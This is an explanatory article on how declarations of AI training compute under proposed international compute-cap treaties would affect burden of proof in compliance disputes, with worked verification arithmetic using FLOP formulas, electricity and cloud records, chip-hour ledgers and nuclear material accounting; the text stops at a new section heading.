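# How prior declarations shift the burden of proof in disputes over AI training runs near a compute cap

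## What are a compute cap, a reporting tier and a burden of proof?

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several research and campaign groups have drafted international agreements around such a cap, mostly because they fear that far more capable AI systems could escape human control. Most drafts that specify a figure for the cap also specify a lower one. Training runs between the two figures fall in a reporting tier, where they are legal but the operator (the company or state body that conducts the run) must tell the authorities beforehand.

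The lower tier lets the authorities watch runs that come close to the cap. It may also change what happens when one state accuses another of breaking the cap. Ordinarily, the accuser would have to find a run and work out its size. If the operator has already declared a figure, the accuser can compare it with any evidence that turns up, and the operator is left to explain any difference. People often call this a shift in the burden of proof, but that phrase has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

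### Training runs and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets these parameters. The developer's chips repeatedly pass data through the model, measure its errors and adjust the parameters slightly, often for weeks. Developers usually begin with one large run on general data, called pre-training, and then do smaller runs, called post-training, to adapt the model for particular uses.

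A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, is the car's speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in a common 16-bit number format. A thousand H100s running at half that speed would take a little over three weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros.

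There is no agreed standard for counting the computation used to train a model, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the European Union's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Two honest parties could therefore give different totals for the same model unless their treaty fixed the counting rule first.

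### Why drafters count computation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every kind of thinking), has published a draft treaty that limits compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The drafters worry about what a model can do, and MIRI's explanation of the treaty's numbers, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, concedes that a limit on capabilities would be better. But developers only learn a model's capabilities after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. They can estimate compute before the run starts, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips.

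Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular mathematical relationships in which a model's prediction errors fall as its compute, data and parameters grow. Practical skills improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

As algorithms improve, training a model to a given level of capability takes less compute. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold each year, and thinks the recent trend is much faster. A fixed cap therefore permits more capable models every year. MIRI also acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, and describes its own cap as a gamble.

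For reasons like these, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute thresholds as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny of a model. A reporting tier fits that advice. A cap relies more heavily on compute as a proxy for danger, since a run just above the line is illegal whether or not the resulting model is dangerous. But a number leaves less to argue about than a phrase like "dangerous AI" would, so disputes about a cap are mostly about measurement.

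### The two tiers in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out MIRI's full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. Under the treaty's compute cap, no party may conduct or permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP.

Before starting a training run of 10^22 up to 10^24 FLOP, a party must report it to the treaty's technical body. The report must include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. To be legal, the run also needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, and either side can refuse. The technical body may ask for copies of the model during training, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Developers don't need permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

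A declaration here is a formal statement to the treaty body of a training run's planned or actual compute, with supporting records. The MIRI version requires much more. The estimate of total FLOP is probably the most useful item in a later dispute about the cap, though, because it gives the verifier (whoever checks declarations against evidence) a number to test.

Post-training has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, including ones trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, but they class any further training of those models as post-training. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would therefore be legal, with approval, if it built a new model from scratch, but a breach if it further trained a model from before the treaty. The parties could agree on the size of a run and still disagree about whether it broke the rules.

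These thresholds are low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI estimates that a run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold for thirty days, but keeping the change for longer would require American and Chinese agreement. The technical body could also exempt activities such as medical AI or safety testing.

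The draft would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. MIRI calculates that such a cluster would need 730 days to reach the cap, assuming every chip works at its full rated speed throughout. By the same arithmetic, it would reach 10^22 FLOP, where the reporting tier begins, in about a week. It would therefore be much easier to use unmonitored chips for an undeclared run, meaning one that is large enough to require a declaration but for which nobody filed one, than to use them to break the cap.

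### Other drafts, other figures

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) surveys eight proposals, four of which specify compute thresholds: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Draft | Cap (FLOP) | Lower tier starts at (FLOP) | What the lower tier requires |
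|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Declaration, approval, monitoring |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | No FLOP-based tier |

The drafts put the cap at very different levels. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be a hundred times over the limit in the MIRI draft, but an operator could carry it out with a licence under the Miotti and Aguirre drafts. All three drafts that have a lower tier start it at a hundredth of the cap. How far an operator would have to understate a run's size to hide a breach depends on where the declared size falls within that tier. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, an operator who declares 10^22 FLOP would have to understate the run's size a hundredfold, while one who declares 9 × 10^23 FLOP would have to understate it by only a little over 10%.

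### Has anyone adopted a cap?

No treaty with a compute cap is known to be in force as of early December 2026. National and regional law has gone part of the way towards a reporting tier. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 the first living example of a compute threshold. President Trump later revoked the order. The EU's AI Act also has a threshold, as did a bill that California's legislature passed and the governor vetoed. All of these measures use compute to decide which models face extra duties, and none bans a run for being too large.

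Governments have been discussing measures other than a compute cap, including an alert system and a shared principle, neither of which sets a number that someone could be accused of exceeding. Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries were discussing a mechanism for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that on November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, supports using Britain's G20 presidency to pursue global guardrails but warns that this needs the support of Washington and Beijing.

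Several leading figures said in September that AI development needs to slow down, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, but the industry is divided over how far to go. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes an essay in which Amodei ranked possible international deals by difficulty and put a "speed limit" on self-improving AI among the hardest. In November, Amodei (2026) still called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland (2026) replied to that passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, which supports an international slowdown deal and links to the MIRI draft as one candidate. For now the draft is a goal for negotiations, so any account of how disputes under it would go has to rest on its text and on experience from other fields.

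### The vocabulary of proof

Koopmanschap and Barten deal with the technical side of verification and leave it to other researchers to work out how signatories should settle disputes. The terms used for settling disputes come from the courts, and a quarrel over a rental deposit can explain them. Suppose a tenant moves out, and the landlord keeps the deposit because of a scratch on the floor.

The burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the evidence leaves a fact in doubt. For example, a landlord who claims a tenant's deposit to cover a scratch bears this burden, so the landlord has to return the money if nobody can tell whether the tenant made the scratch.

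The burden of production is the duty to present evidence on a point, and it can pass between the parties during a dispute. In a dispute over a damaged floor, once the landlord shows a photograph of the floor unmarked on the day the tenant moved in, the tenant needs evidence in reply, such as a message in which the landlord's plumber admits causing the damage.

The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be. An adjudicator deciding about the deposit might need to find only that the tenant more likely than not made the scratch, while a criminal court trying the same tenant for vandalism would have to be sure.

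A rebuttable presumption is a rule that once a party proves one fact, a second fact is taken as true unless the other side disproves it. For example, a lease might say that a check-in list counts as accurate once the tenant signs it. If the signed list records the floor as unmarked, the floor is taken to have been unmarked unless the tenant proves the list wrong.

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a judge draws against a party because that party withheld evidence it could have produced. If the landlord has photographs from before the tenancy and refuses to show them, the adjudicator may conclude that they show the scratch.

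### Two ways to shift a burden

A treaty can shift the burden by moving the legal rule. Suppose an article provided that any undeclared run counts as over the cap unless the operator proves otherwise. The operator would then lose whenever the evidence left the size of the run in doubt. (Scher and colleagues wrote a rule of this family into their draft, about the purpose behind unauthorised AI development.)

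The burden can also shift in practice even when the rule stays the same. Suppose an operator declared 6 × 10^23 FLOP and the verifier's measurements point to 1.5 × 10^24, well over a cap of 10^24. The accuser still has to prove the breach, but an operator who doesn't respond to the measurements will probably lose.

Suppose the standard of proof is 90%, although courts seldom put figures on such standards, and let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the run broke the cap. If the accuser bears the burden of persuasion, the accuser wins only when p is above 0.9. If the operator bears it instead, and must show with 90% confidence that the run stayed under the cap, the accuser wins unless p is below 0.1. Moving the burden therefore changes the outcome for any p from 0.1 to 0.9. Under a standard of "more likely than not", it changes the outcome only in an exact tie, so who bears the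 burden matters most when the standard is high.

A practical shift in the burden of proof changes p but not those cut-offs. A declared figure that conflicts with the measurements can raise p, and a good explanation from the operator can lower it again. Neither change requires a treaty rule about who has to prove what.

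## What does a declaration change about a later dispute?

Suppose a treaty had a compute cap but no reporting tier. A state that accused another of breaking the cap would have to show that a training run took place, that it used more FLOP than the cap allows, and who ran it.

None of this is easy to establish from outside. A data centre that trains a model can look much like one that runs finished models for users. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to tell the two apart from measurements such as power use if a well-resourced state were trying to cheat. The chips may also belong to a cloud company that rents them out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a verifier may not know whether to blame the cloud company or its customer, or whether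 a government was behind the violation. A cloud company's records put only an upper limit on the size of a customer's training run, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission. The customer may have spent some of the rented chip time on other work.

If an accuser must prove that a training run took place, who conducted it, and how large it was, and is 95% sure of each fact, the probability that all three are true is about 86%, assuming the doubts are independent. That falls short of a 90% standard of proof. If the operator's own declaration establishes the first two facts, only the doubt about size remains, and the probability rises to 95%.

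### Three kinds of dispute

With a reporting tier, an accusation falls into one of three cases, depending on whether the operator declared the run and, if so, whether the declared figure fits the evidence.

| Case | What is in dispute | Evidence that bears on it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared run that matches the evidence | Usually nothing; at most, whether the declaration covers the whole run | Declared estimate, code and data; readings from the facility; copies of the model | Operator and verifier |
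| Declared run that conflicts with the evidence | The run's size, and the reason for the difference | The same, plus training logs, usage records and changes to the plan | Mostly the operator; also the verifier and any cloud company |
| Undeclared run | Whether a run took place, who conducted it, and whether it was large enough to need a declaration | Satellite images, power records, chip sales, testimony, sometimes the model itself | Intelligence agencies, electricity suppliers, chip sellers and insiders; the operator has the best records of its size |

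A declaration that matches the later evidence protects an honest operator. Suppose a rival state claims that a facility was busy enough in March for a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the operator declared a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in February, along with what the other chips were doing, it can answer with records filed before the accusation.

A match doesn't prove that the operator obeyed the cap, though. An operator could honestly declare 9 × 10^23 FLOP at one site and secretly do another 2 × 10^23 FLOP of the same run elsewhere, for a total of 1.1 × 10^24. To address this, Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as halving the thresholds the verifier uses to check each kind of site.

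When the declaration conflicts with the evidence, the dispute is about a run whose existence and location are already known. The operator will usually have understood its own plans well. Erben and colleagues list the points at which a developer learns how much compute a run will take, from early planning, up to a year before the run, to the end of training. They recommend that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to the run, between a few days and two weeks before it starts. By then a developer knows which chips it will use, how efficiently they should work, and the shortest and longest times the run should take. A run that lasts twice the longest planned time therefore needs an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, such as hardware failures that forced the developer to repeat some of the work, and the training logs should record those failures.

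The dispute procedure in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues suits disagreements over declared numbers. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. That is probably enough time to explain why two numbers differ, if the operator has kept its records, but very little time to investigate a rumour about a secret data centre.

When a run is undeclared, the accuser still has to find it and identify the operator, but no longer has to prove that the run passed the cap, because failing to declare it is already a breach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a US-China agreement with no cap. Each side may train models of any size, as long as it declares runs above a set size and lets the other side monitor them. Under such an agreement, a dispute about an undeclared run would end once the accuser had shown that the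 run was large enough to need declaring.

The duty to report can also help establish who was responsible. Baker and colleagues argue that a cloud company or host government should notice a violation on its own chips or territory sooner than an international verifier would. If it stays silent, that may indicate that it was involved. The MIRI draft requires a state that discovers an illegal run to report it and stop it.

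### Why is the duty to declare easier to enforce than the cap?

A verifier might find evidence of an undeclared run and estimate its size at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, accurate to within a factor of ten. The true figure could then be anywhere from 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^24. The cap of 10^24 lies inside that range, so the estimate doesn't show whether the run broke it. But even the bottom of the range is three times the reporting threshold of 10^22, so the estimate proves that the operator should have declared the run.

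This works for every run that breaks the cap. If a run's true size is above 10^24 FLOP, an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten will be above 10^23. Dividing that estimate by ten, to allow for the largest possible error, still gives a figure above 10^22. A verifier with such crude measurements could prove a breach of the cap only if its estimate was above 10^25.

A hundredfold gap between the two thresholds leaves room for errors of up to a factor of ten in either direction, while a tenfold gap would leave room for only about a factor of three. The MIRI draft has a tenfold gap for post-training, where the cap is 10^23 FLOP, so the verifier would need more accurate measurements there.

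The estimate also has to be of compute actually used for training. Evidence that a company rented enough chips for a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP doesn't show that it trained anything. One alternative, described by Erben and colleagues, is to estimate the training compute from the model's test scores, using the scaling laws that relate the two. This estimate could be badly wrong if the developer's algorithms were better than the verifier assumed, but it might not need to be very accurate in a dispute about the duty to declare.

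The duty to declare also applies much earlier than the cap. A training run on the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would trigger the duty after about a week and reach the cap after about two years. If an operator secretly trained a model on these chips, an inspector who found them in the third week could already prove a breach of the duty.

Larger clusters leave less time, since 1,000 H100s running at the same rate would pass 10^22 FLOP in under three hours and 10^24 in about twelve days. However, the MIRI draft allows clusters of that size only in monitored facilities, so a hidden one would be illegal before it trained anything. Each state has to give the treaty body a register of the chips in these facilities, with their locations and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days.

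Proving the lesser breach could still have serious consequences. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty's Executive Council can respond to any violation by imposing extra monitoring, requiring a state to give up chips or calling for sanctions. The draft doesn't reserve these measures for breaches of the cap. (Whether anyone may presume that an undeclared run also broke the cap is a separate question.)

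A low reporting threshold makes it harder for honest operators to show that they did nothing wrong. In the method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A facility with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the chips work at half their rated 16-bit speed, a run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours, so the operator can rule out a secret run over the cap by accounting for a little more than a fifth of the month's chip time. But a run at a reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP takes only about 5,600 chip-hours, so to rule out any undeclared run the operator would have to account for more than 99% of the month's chip time.

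A reporting tier makes it easier to prove that an operator broke the rules, but harder for an operator to prove that it complied. Unless the treaty specifies how much unexplained chip time is acceptable, a state could accuse the operator of almost any large facility of hiding a small run, and the operator might have no way to refute the accusation.

### What still depends on finding the run

The tier does most for disputes about runs that somebody already knows about. It does much less about runs that nobody has found, as a framework from Baker and colleagues helps to show. They divide verification into checking that declared uses of compute comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Each of these has two parts:

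- For declared uses, the verifier checks that the operator really did the work it described, and that this work met the rules.
- For undeclared uses, the verifier checks that known data centres did nothing beyond what their operators declared, and that nobody has hidden data centres.

Comparing a declared figure with measurements mostly helps check whether the operator described its work accurately. Baker and colleagues warn that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a rational cheater will choose the violation the verifier is least likely to detect. If the verifier gets very good at spotting false declarations, a state that intends to cheat has more reason to declare nothing and hide the chips.

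Hidden data centres may well be the weakest part. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities with at least 10,000 H100s or equivalent are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. In a test they cite, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every facility in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. They think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips are impossible to rule out if a state is actively hiding its facilities.

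A low cap leaves more room for violations at hidden facilities, which declarations do least to expose. A facility with 1,000 H100s could easily escape notice, and would need only weeks to exceed the MIRI draft's cap. Under the Miotti and Aguirre drafts, which set the cap at 10^27 FLOP, the same chips would need about 64 years at half their rated 16-bit speed. Even 100,000 chips would need almost eight months, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that so many would be difficult to conceal.

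Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for secret data centres can be the main safeguard, and prefer to track the chips. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a verifier could follow new ones from the factory to a declared facility. Part of the search for hidden facilities would then also become a comparison of records. If sales records show that a state bought 100,000 chips and its register lists 90,000, the state has to explain where the other 10,000 went. But this comparison relies on the chip register, and declarations of training runs add nothing to it. Existing records also have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips may be impossible to trace to an owner.

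Undeclared work in a known data centre is an easier problem, because the verifier can install equipment there. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving the building. If the verifier later asks, the operator has to show that its declared work matches that traffic, so the verifier doesn't have to guess what the secret work might have been. The method doesn't address hidden data centres.

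Baker and colleagues designed their checks for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s working at half speed for two months would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the MIRI draft's cap. Baker and colleagues also caution that methods based on sampling and approximation may struggle to distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Their checks seem better suited to a cap of 10^27 FLOP, and it is unclear how well they would work for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

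No method will remove all the doubt. Daley argues that governments must make a political judgement about how much they can accept, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when negotiating over nuclear tests. A reporting tier can reduce the number of runs in doubt, but a government that fears hidden data centres will still want intelligence and inspections.

### One run or several?

A declaration can also start a dispute that wouldn't otherwise have come up. Suppose an operator declares three runs of 4 × 10^23 FLOP each, and every measurement agrees. The verifier then learns that the second run started from the first run's model, and the third from the second's. The operator says these were three legal runs, while the accuser says they were one run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the cap.

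The MIRI draft partly addresses this problem by setting a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. The accuser could argue that the second and third runs were post-training, and so four times over that limit. But an operator might respond by dividing the later training into stages of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, and the draft's definitions don't specify whether successive stages count towards a single total.

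Developers may also train in ways that make the question hard to answer honestly. Erben and colleagues describe continuous training, in which a company keeps updating a model for a long time with no clear start or end. They suggest that a developer should give notice when it commits to a training programme it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. Any dispute would then be about how much compute the developer used between two dates, which is simpler to settle than what counts as a run.

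A run can be split across data centres as well as over time. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large run together. If each site declared its share as a separate run, each site's records could be accurate even though the total exceeded the cap. The verifier would have to show that the sites were training the same model, for example by examining copies of the model or the traffic between sites.

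*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal for seven principles of compute accounting, which acknowledges that technical ambiguities in the counting create loopholes. Declarations make some of these loopholes easier to see. For example, a verifier with three declarations of 4 × 10^23 FLOP each can add them up. But this works only for runs large enough to need a declaration. If the treaty counted each piece of a divided run separately, an operator could split slightly more than 10^24 FLOP into 101 pieces, each below 10^22, and would not have to declare any of them.

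## How are declared figures checked against observed evidence?

To check a declared figure, a verifier needs a second estimate of the run's compute, ideally from evidence that the operator doesn't control. All the available methods are rough, so the verifier also needs a rule for how large a discrepancy the operator must explain.

### Two formulas for training compute

In their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues set out two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the hardware:

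training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the chips' average speed as a share of their peak speed. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

The other formula uses the model. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of data, it is:

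training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

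By the model formula, training a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, so they should finish the run in about 17.5 days. If the operator's records show that the chips trained for 40 days, enough for about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, the difference needs explaining.

The model formula leaves out some of the arithmetic that long texts require, but the resulting error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The hardware and model formulas differ from each other by more. Across 23 estimates for models whose developers had published enough information, they typically differed by a factor of about 1.4, and Erben and colleagues put the maximum at about 2.

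An honest operator's two estimates could therefore fall on opposite sides of a cap. Erben and colleagues recommend combining them with a harmonic mean, a type of average that gives more weight to the smaller number. If the model formula gave 7 × 10^23 FLOP and the hardware formula gave 1.4 × 10^24, the harmonic mean would be 9.3 × 10^23 and the ordinary mean 1.05 × 10^24. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the choice of average would decide whether the run was legal, so a treaty would have to specify which one to use.

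Erben and colleagues suggest that a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates would be evidence of non-compliance. That test could catch gross fraud, but it is far too loose for disputes near a cap, because an operator could declare 6 × 10^23 FLOP, use nine times as much, and still pass.

Both formulas also depend on numbers the operator supplies. An operator who lies consistently about the chips, the model and the data can make the two results agree. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing the results can't expose such fraud, and that direct verification would require access to the hardware.

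### Electricity and cloud records

Without asking the operator, the verifier can estimate chip-hours by dividing the energy the facility used by the average power per chip. The verifier then puts the result into the hardware formula.

Suppose a facility's meter records 910 megawatt-hours during a run its operator declared at 6 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 needs about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so that much energy could run H100s for 910,000 chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that would produce about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The declared run should have needed only about 420 megawatt-hours.

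The operator might reply that its chips reached only 18.5% utilisation, in which case the electricity used would fit the declared figure. That utilisation is slightly below the normal range. The training logs should show whether the claim is true, since they record how many tokens the chips processed per second.

Cloud companies' records are another source of evidence, since these companies already track which chips a customer uses and for how long for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such records as usable today, but notes that one company's records don't cover chips that the customer owns or rents elsewhere. The records are also less independent if the cloud company and the AI developer belong to the same group. A regulator may also have no power to demand them. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where EU law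 can't easily reach them. A treaty could solve that problem for its members by requiring them to share the records.

So far, governments have relied on developers to report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed EU, US and British policy in April 2026 and found no independent technical system for checking the figures.

### Material balance accounting

Nuclear inspectors have spent decades comparing declared quantities with measured ones. Their main method, material balance accounting, resembles checking a bank statement. For a set period, they take the amount of nuclear material a plant had at the start, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what the plant has at the end. A glossary entry from the US Department of Energy defines the difference as "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

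MUF = (starting stock + increases − decreases) − ending stock

A plant that starts with 100 kg of uranium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg should have 110 kg left. If it has only 107.8 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2.2 kg.

If a plant handles only separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, staff can count them and the MUF should be zero. A plant that processes powder or liquid will rarely get zero, because every measurement has some error and processing causes small differences. Inspectors therefore combine the errors of all the measurements into a standard deviation for the MUF. If the standard deviation were 1 kg, a shortfall of 2.2 kg or more would occur by chance about once in 70 periods.

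An operator who stole the 2.2 kg could defeat this test by recording an ending stock of 110 kg. Inspectors guard against that by measuring a random sample of the stock themselves. Suppose the operator's labels show 55 containers with 2 kg in each, and the inspectors find an average of 1.96 kg in those they weigh. The operator-inspector difference is 0.04 kg per container, or 2.2 kg for the whole stock. The inspectors then work out whether errors in both sides' measurements could explain the difference.

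Both tests have equivalents for compute. When a verifier compares a declared 6 × 10^23 FLOP with its own estimate, it calculates an operator-inspector difference. A chip-hour ledger, the register of chip use behind Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting, is a kind of material balance. The total supply is easier to establish for chip-hours than for uranium, because a thousand chips always supply a thousand chip-hours every hour, so the verifier only has to count the chips. But an idle chip-hour leaves nothing to measure, unlike leftover uranium, which a plant can reweigh. Unless somebody recorded at the time that the chip was idle, the verifier has to take the operator's word for it.

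Under the standard nuclear agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) states how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. It doesn't have to establish who took the material or why. A compute verifier could likewise publish an estimate with its margin of error and leave the question of guilt to whoever settles disputes.

### One run, two tests

The operator discussed earlier declared 6 × 10^23 FLOP under a cap of 10^24. If the verifier's method has a 95% error of a factor of 2, then 95% of its estimates fall between half and twice the true figure. Such errors are easiest to treat on a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving are steps of equal size. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the estimate is then ln 2 ÷ 1.96, or about 0.35.

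The verifier chooses a threshold that rejects an honest declaration at most 5% of the time. On a normal curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.35 in the natural logarithm of the estimate, that corresponds to a factor of about 1.79. The verifier can therefore reject a declaration of 6 × 10^23 FLOP if its own estimate is above about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. By the same reasoning, it can prove a breach of the 10^24 FLOP cap only if its estimate is above about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

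| Verifier's estimate (FLOP) | Declared figure | Breach of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5.6 × 10^23 | Not rejected | Disproved |
| 5.6 × 10^23 to 1.07 × 10^24 | Not rejected | Neither proved nor disproved |
| 1.07 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^24 | Rejected | Neither proved nor disproved |
| Above 1.8 × 10^24 | Rejected | Proved |

The electricity readings gave an estimate of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the declaration were true, an estimate that high would turn up only about 1.4% of the time, so the verifier can reject the declaration. But if the operator had used exactly 10^24 FLOP, which is legal, an estimate that high would turn up about 23% of the time, so the readings don't prove a breach.

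Who wins therefore depends on who bears the burden of persuasion. If the verifier had no other reason to favour any particular run size, the probability that the run broke the cap would be about 77%. Under a 90% standard of proof, an accuser who had to prove a breach would lose. An operator who had to prove compliance would also lose, because the probability of compliance would be only about 23%. An operator who wins on the cap may still be penalised for a false declaration.

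Requiring operators to prove their innocence with measurements this crude would be harsh. If an operator used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the verifier's estimate would be below 5.6 × 10^23 only about 42% of the time. In the other 58% of cases, the honest operator would need more evidence to show that it complied.

The declaration makes cheating easier to detect. If the operator declared 6 × 10^23 FLOP but used 1.2 × 10^24, the verifier would reject the declaration about 62% of the time, but prove a breach of the cap only about 13% of the time. If the operator used 2 × 10^24, those rates would rise to about 96% and 62%. This advantage shrinks as the declared figure gets closer to the cap. If the operator declared 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the two tests would be almost identical.

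More precise measurements would leave fewer cases undecided. If the 95% error were a factor of 1.2, the verifier could reject the declaration with an estimate above 7.0 × 10^23 FLOP and prove a breach with one above 1.17 × 10^24, so an estimate of 1.3 × 10^24 would do both. Repeating a crude measurement only helps if the errors are independent. For example, a verifier who wrongly assumes 40% utilisation will make the same mistake every time.

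A 5% error rate also means that if 100 operators made honest declarations, the verifier could reject about five of them. It would be sensible to demand records first after a rejection, and to impose a penalty only if the records don't explain the difference.

### The chip-hour ledger

A ledger covers all of a facility's chip time, so it can also help to settle a dispute about a single run.

Over 90 days, 1,000 H100s supply 2.16 million chip-hours, enough for about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP at their rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 40% utilisation. A run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP would take about 700,000 chip-hours, or a third of the total. If the operator can show that about two thirds of the chip-hours went to other work, too few remain for a run over the cap.

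Here is what such a ledger might look like, with invented figures:

| Use | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running models for users | 1,080,000 | 50% |
| Declared training run (6 × 10^23 FLOP) | 421,000 | 19.5% |
| Repairs and idle time | 324,000 | 15% |
| Experiments too small to declare | 130,000 | 6% |
| Unexplained | 205,000 | 9.5% |

The chips could have performed about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP during the unexplained hours, which is much too little for a separate run over the cap. If those hours were a hidden part of the declared run, the run would have used 8.9 × 10^23 FLOP in total, still under the cap. But if the chips reached 60% utilisation during the hidden hours, they would have added 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP and taken the run slightly over the cap.

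This possibility makes the operator's task harder, because only 4 × 10^23 extra FLOP, or about 281,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, would bring the declared run up to the cap. To rule that out, the operator has to account for about 87% of the facility's time, including the declared run itself. The treaty would also have to specify the utilisation and number format that the verifier should assume. Erben and colleagues note that chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a cautious verifier might have to assume that twice as much computation could have been done in the unexplained hours.

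An operator could also falsify entries, for example by recording hidden training as running models for users, the largest item in the table. Random checks can guard against this with little effort. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the standard formula: if a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, the verifier would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified 0.1% of its records.

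The operator in the example would have to falsify the records for about 13% of its chip-hours to hide enough training to break the cap. If the verifier checked 22 chip-hours at random, it would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one with a false record. It would still need a way to recognise that the record was false, such as rerunning the recorded work.

### Ledgers for whole companies

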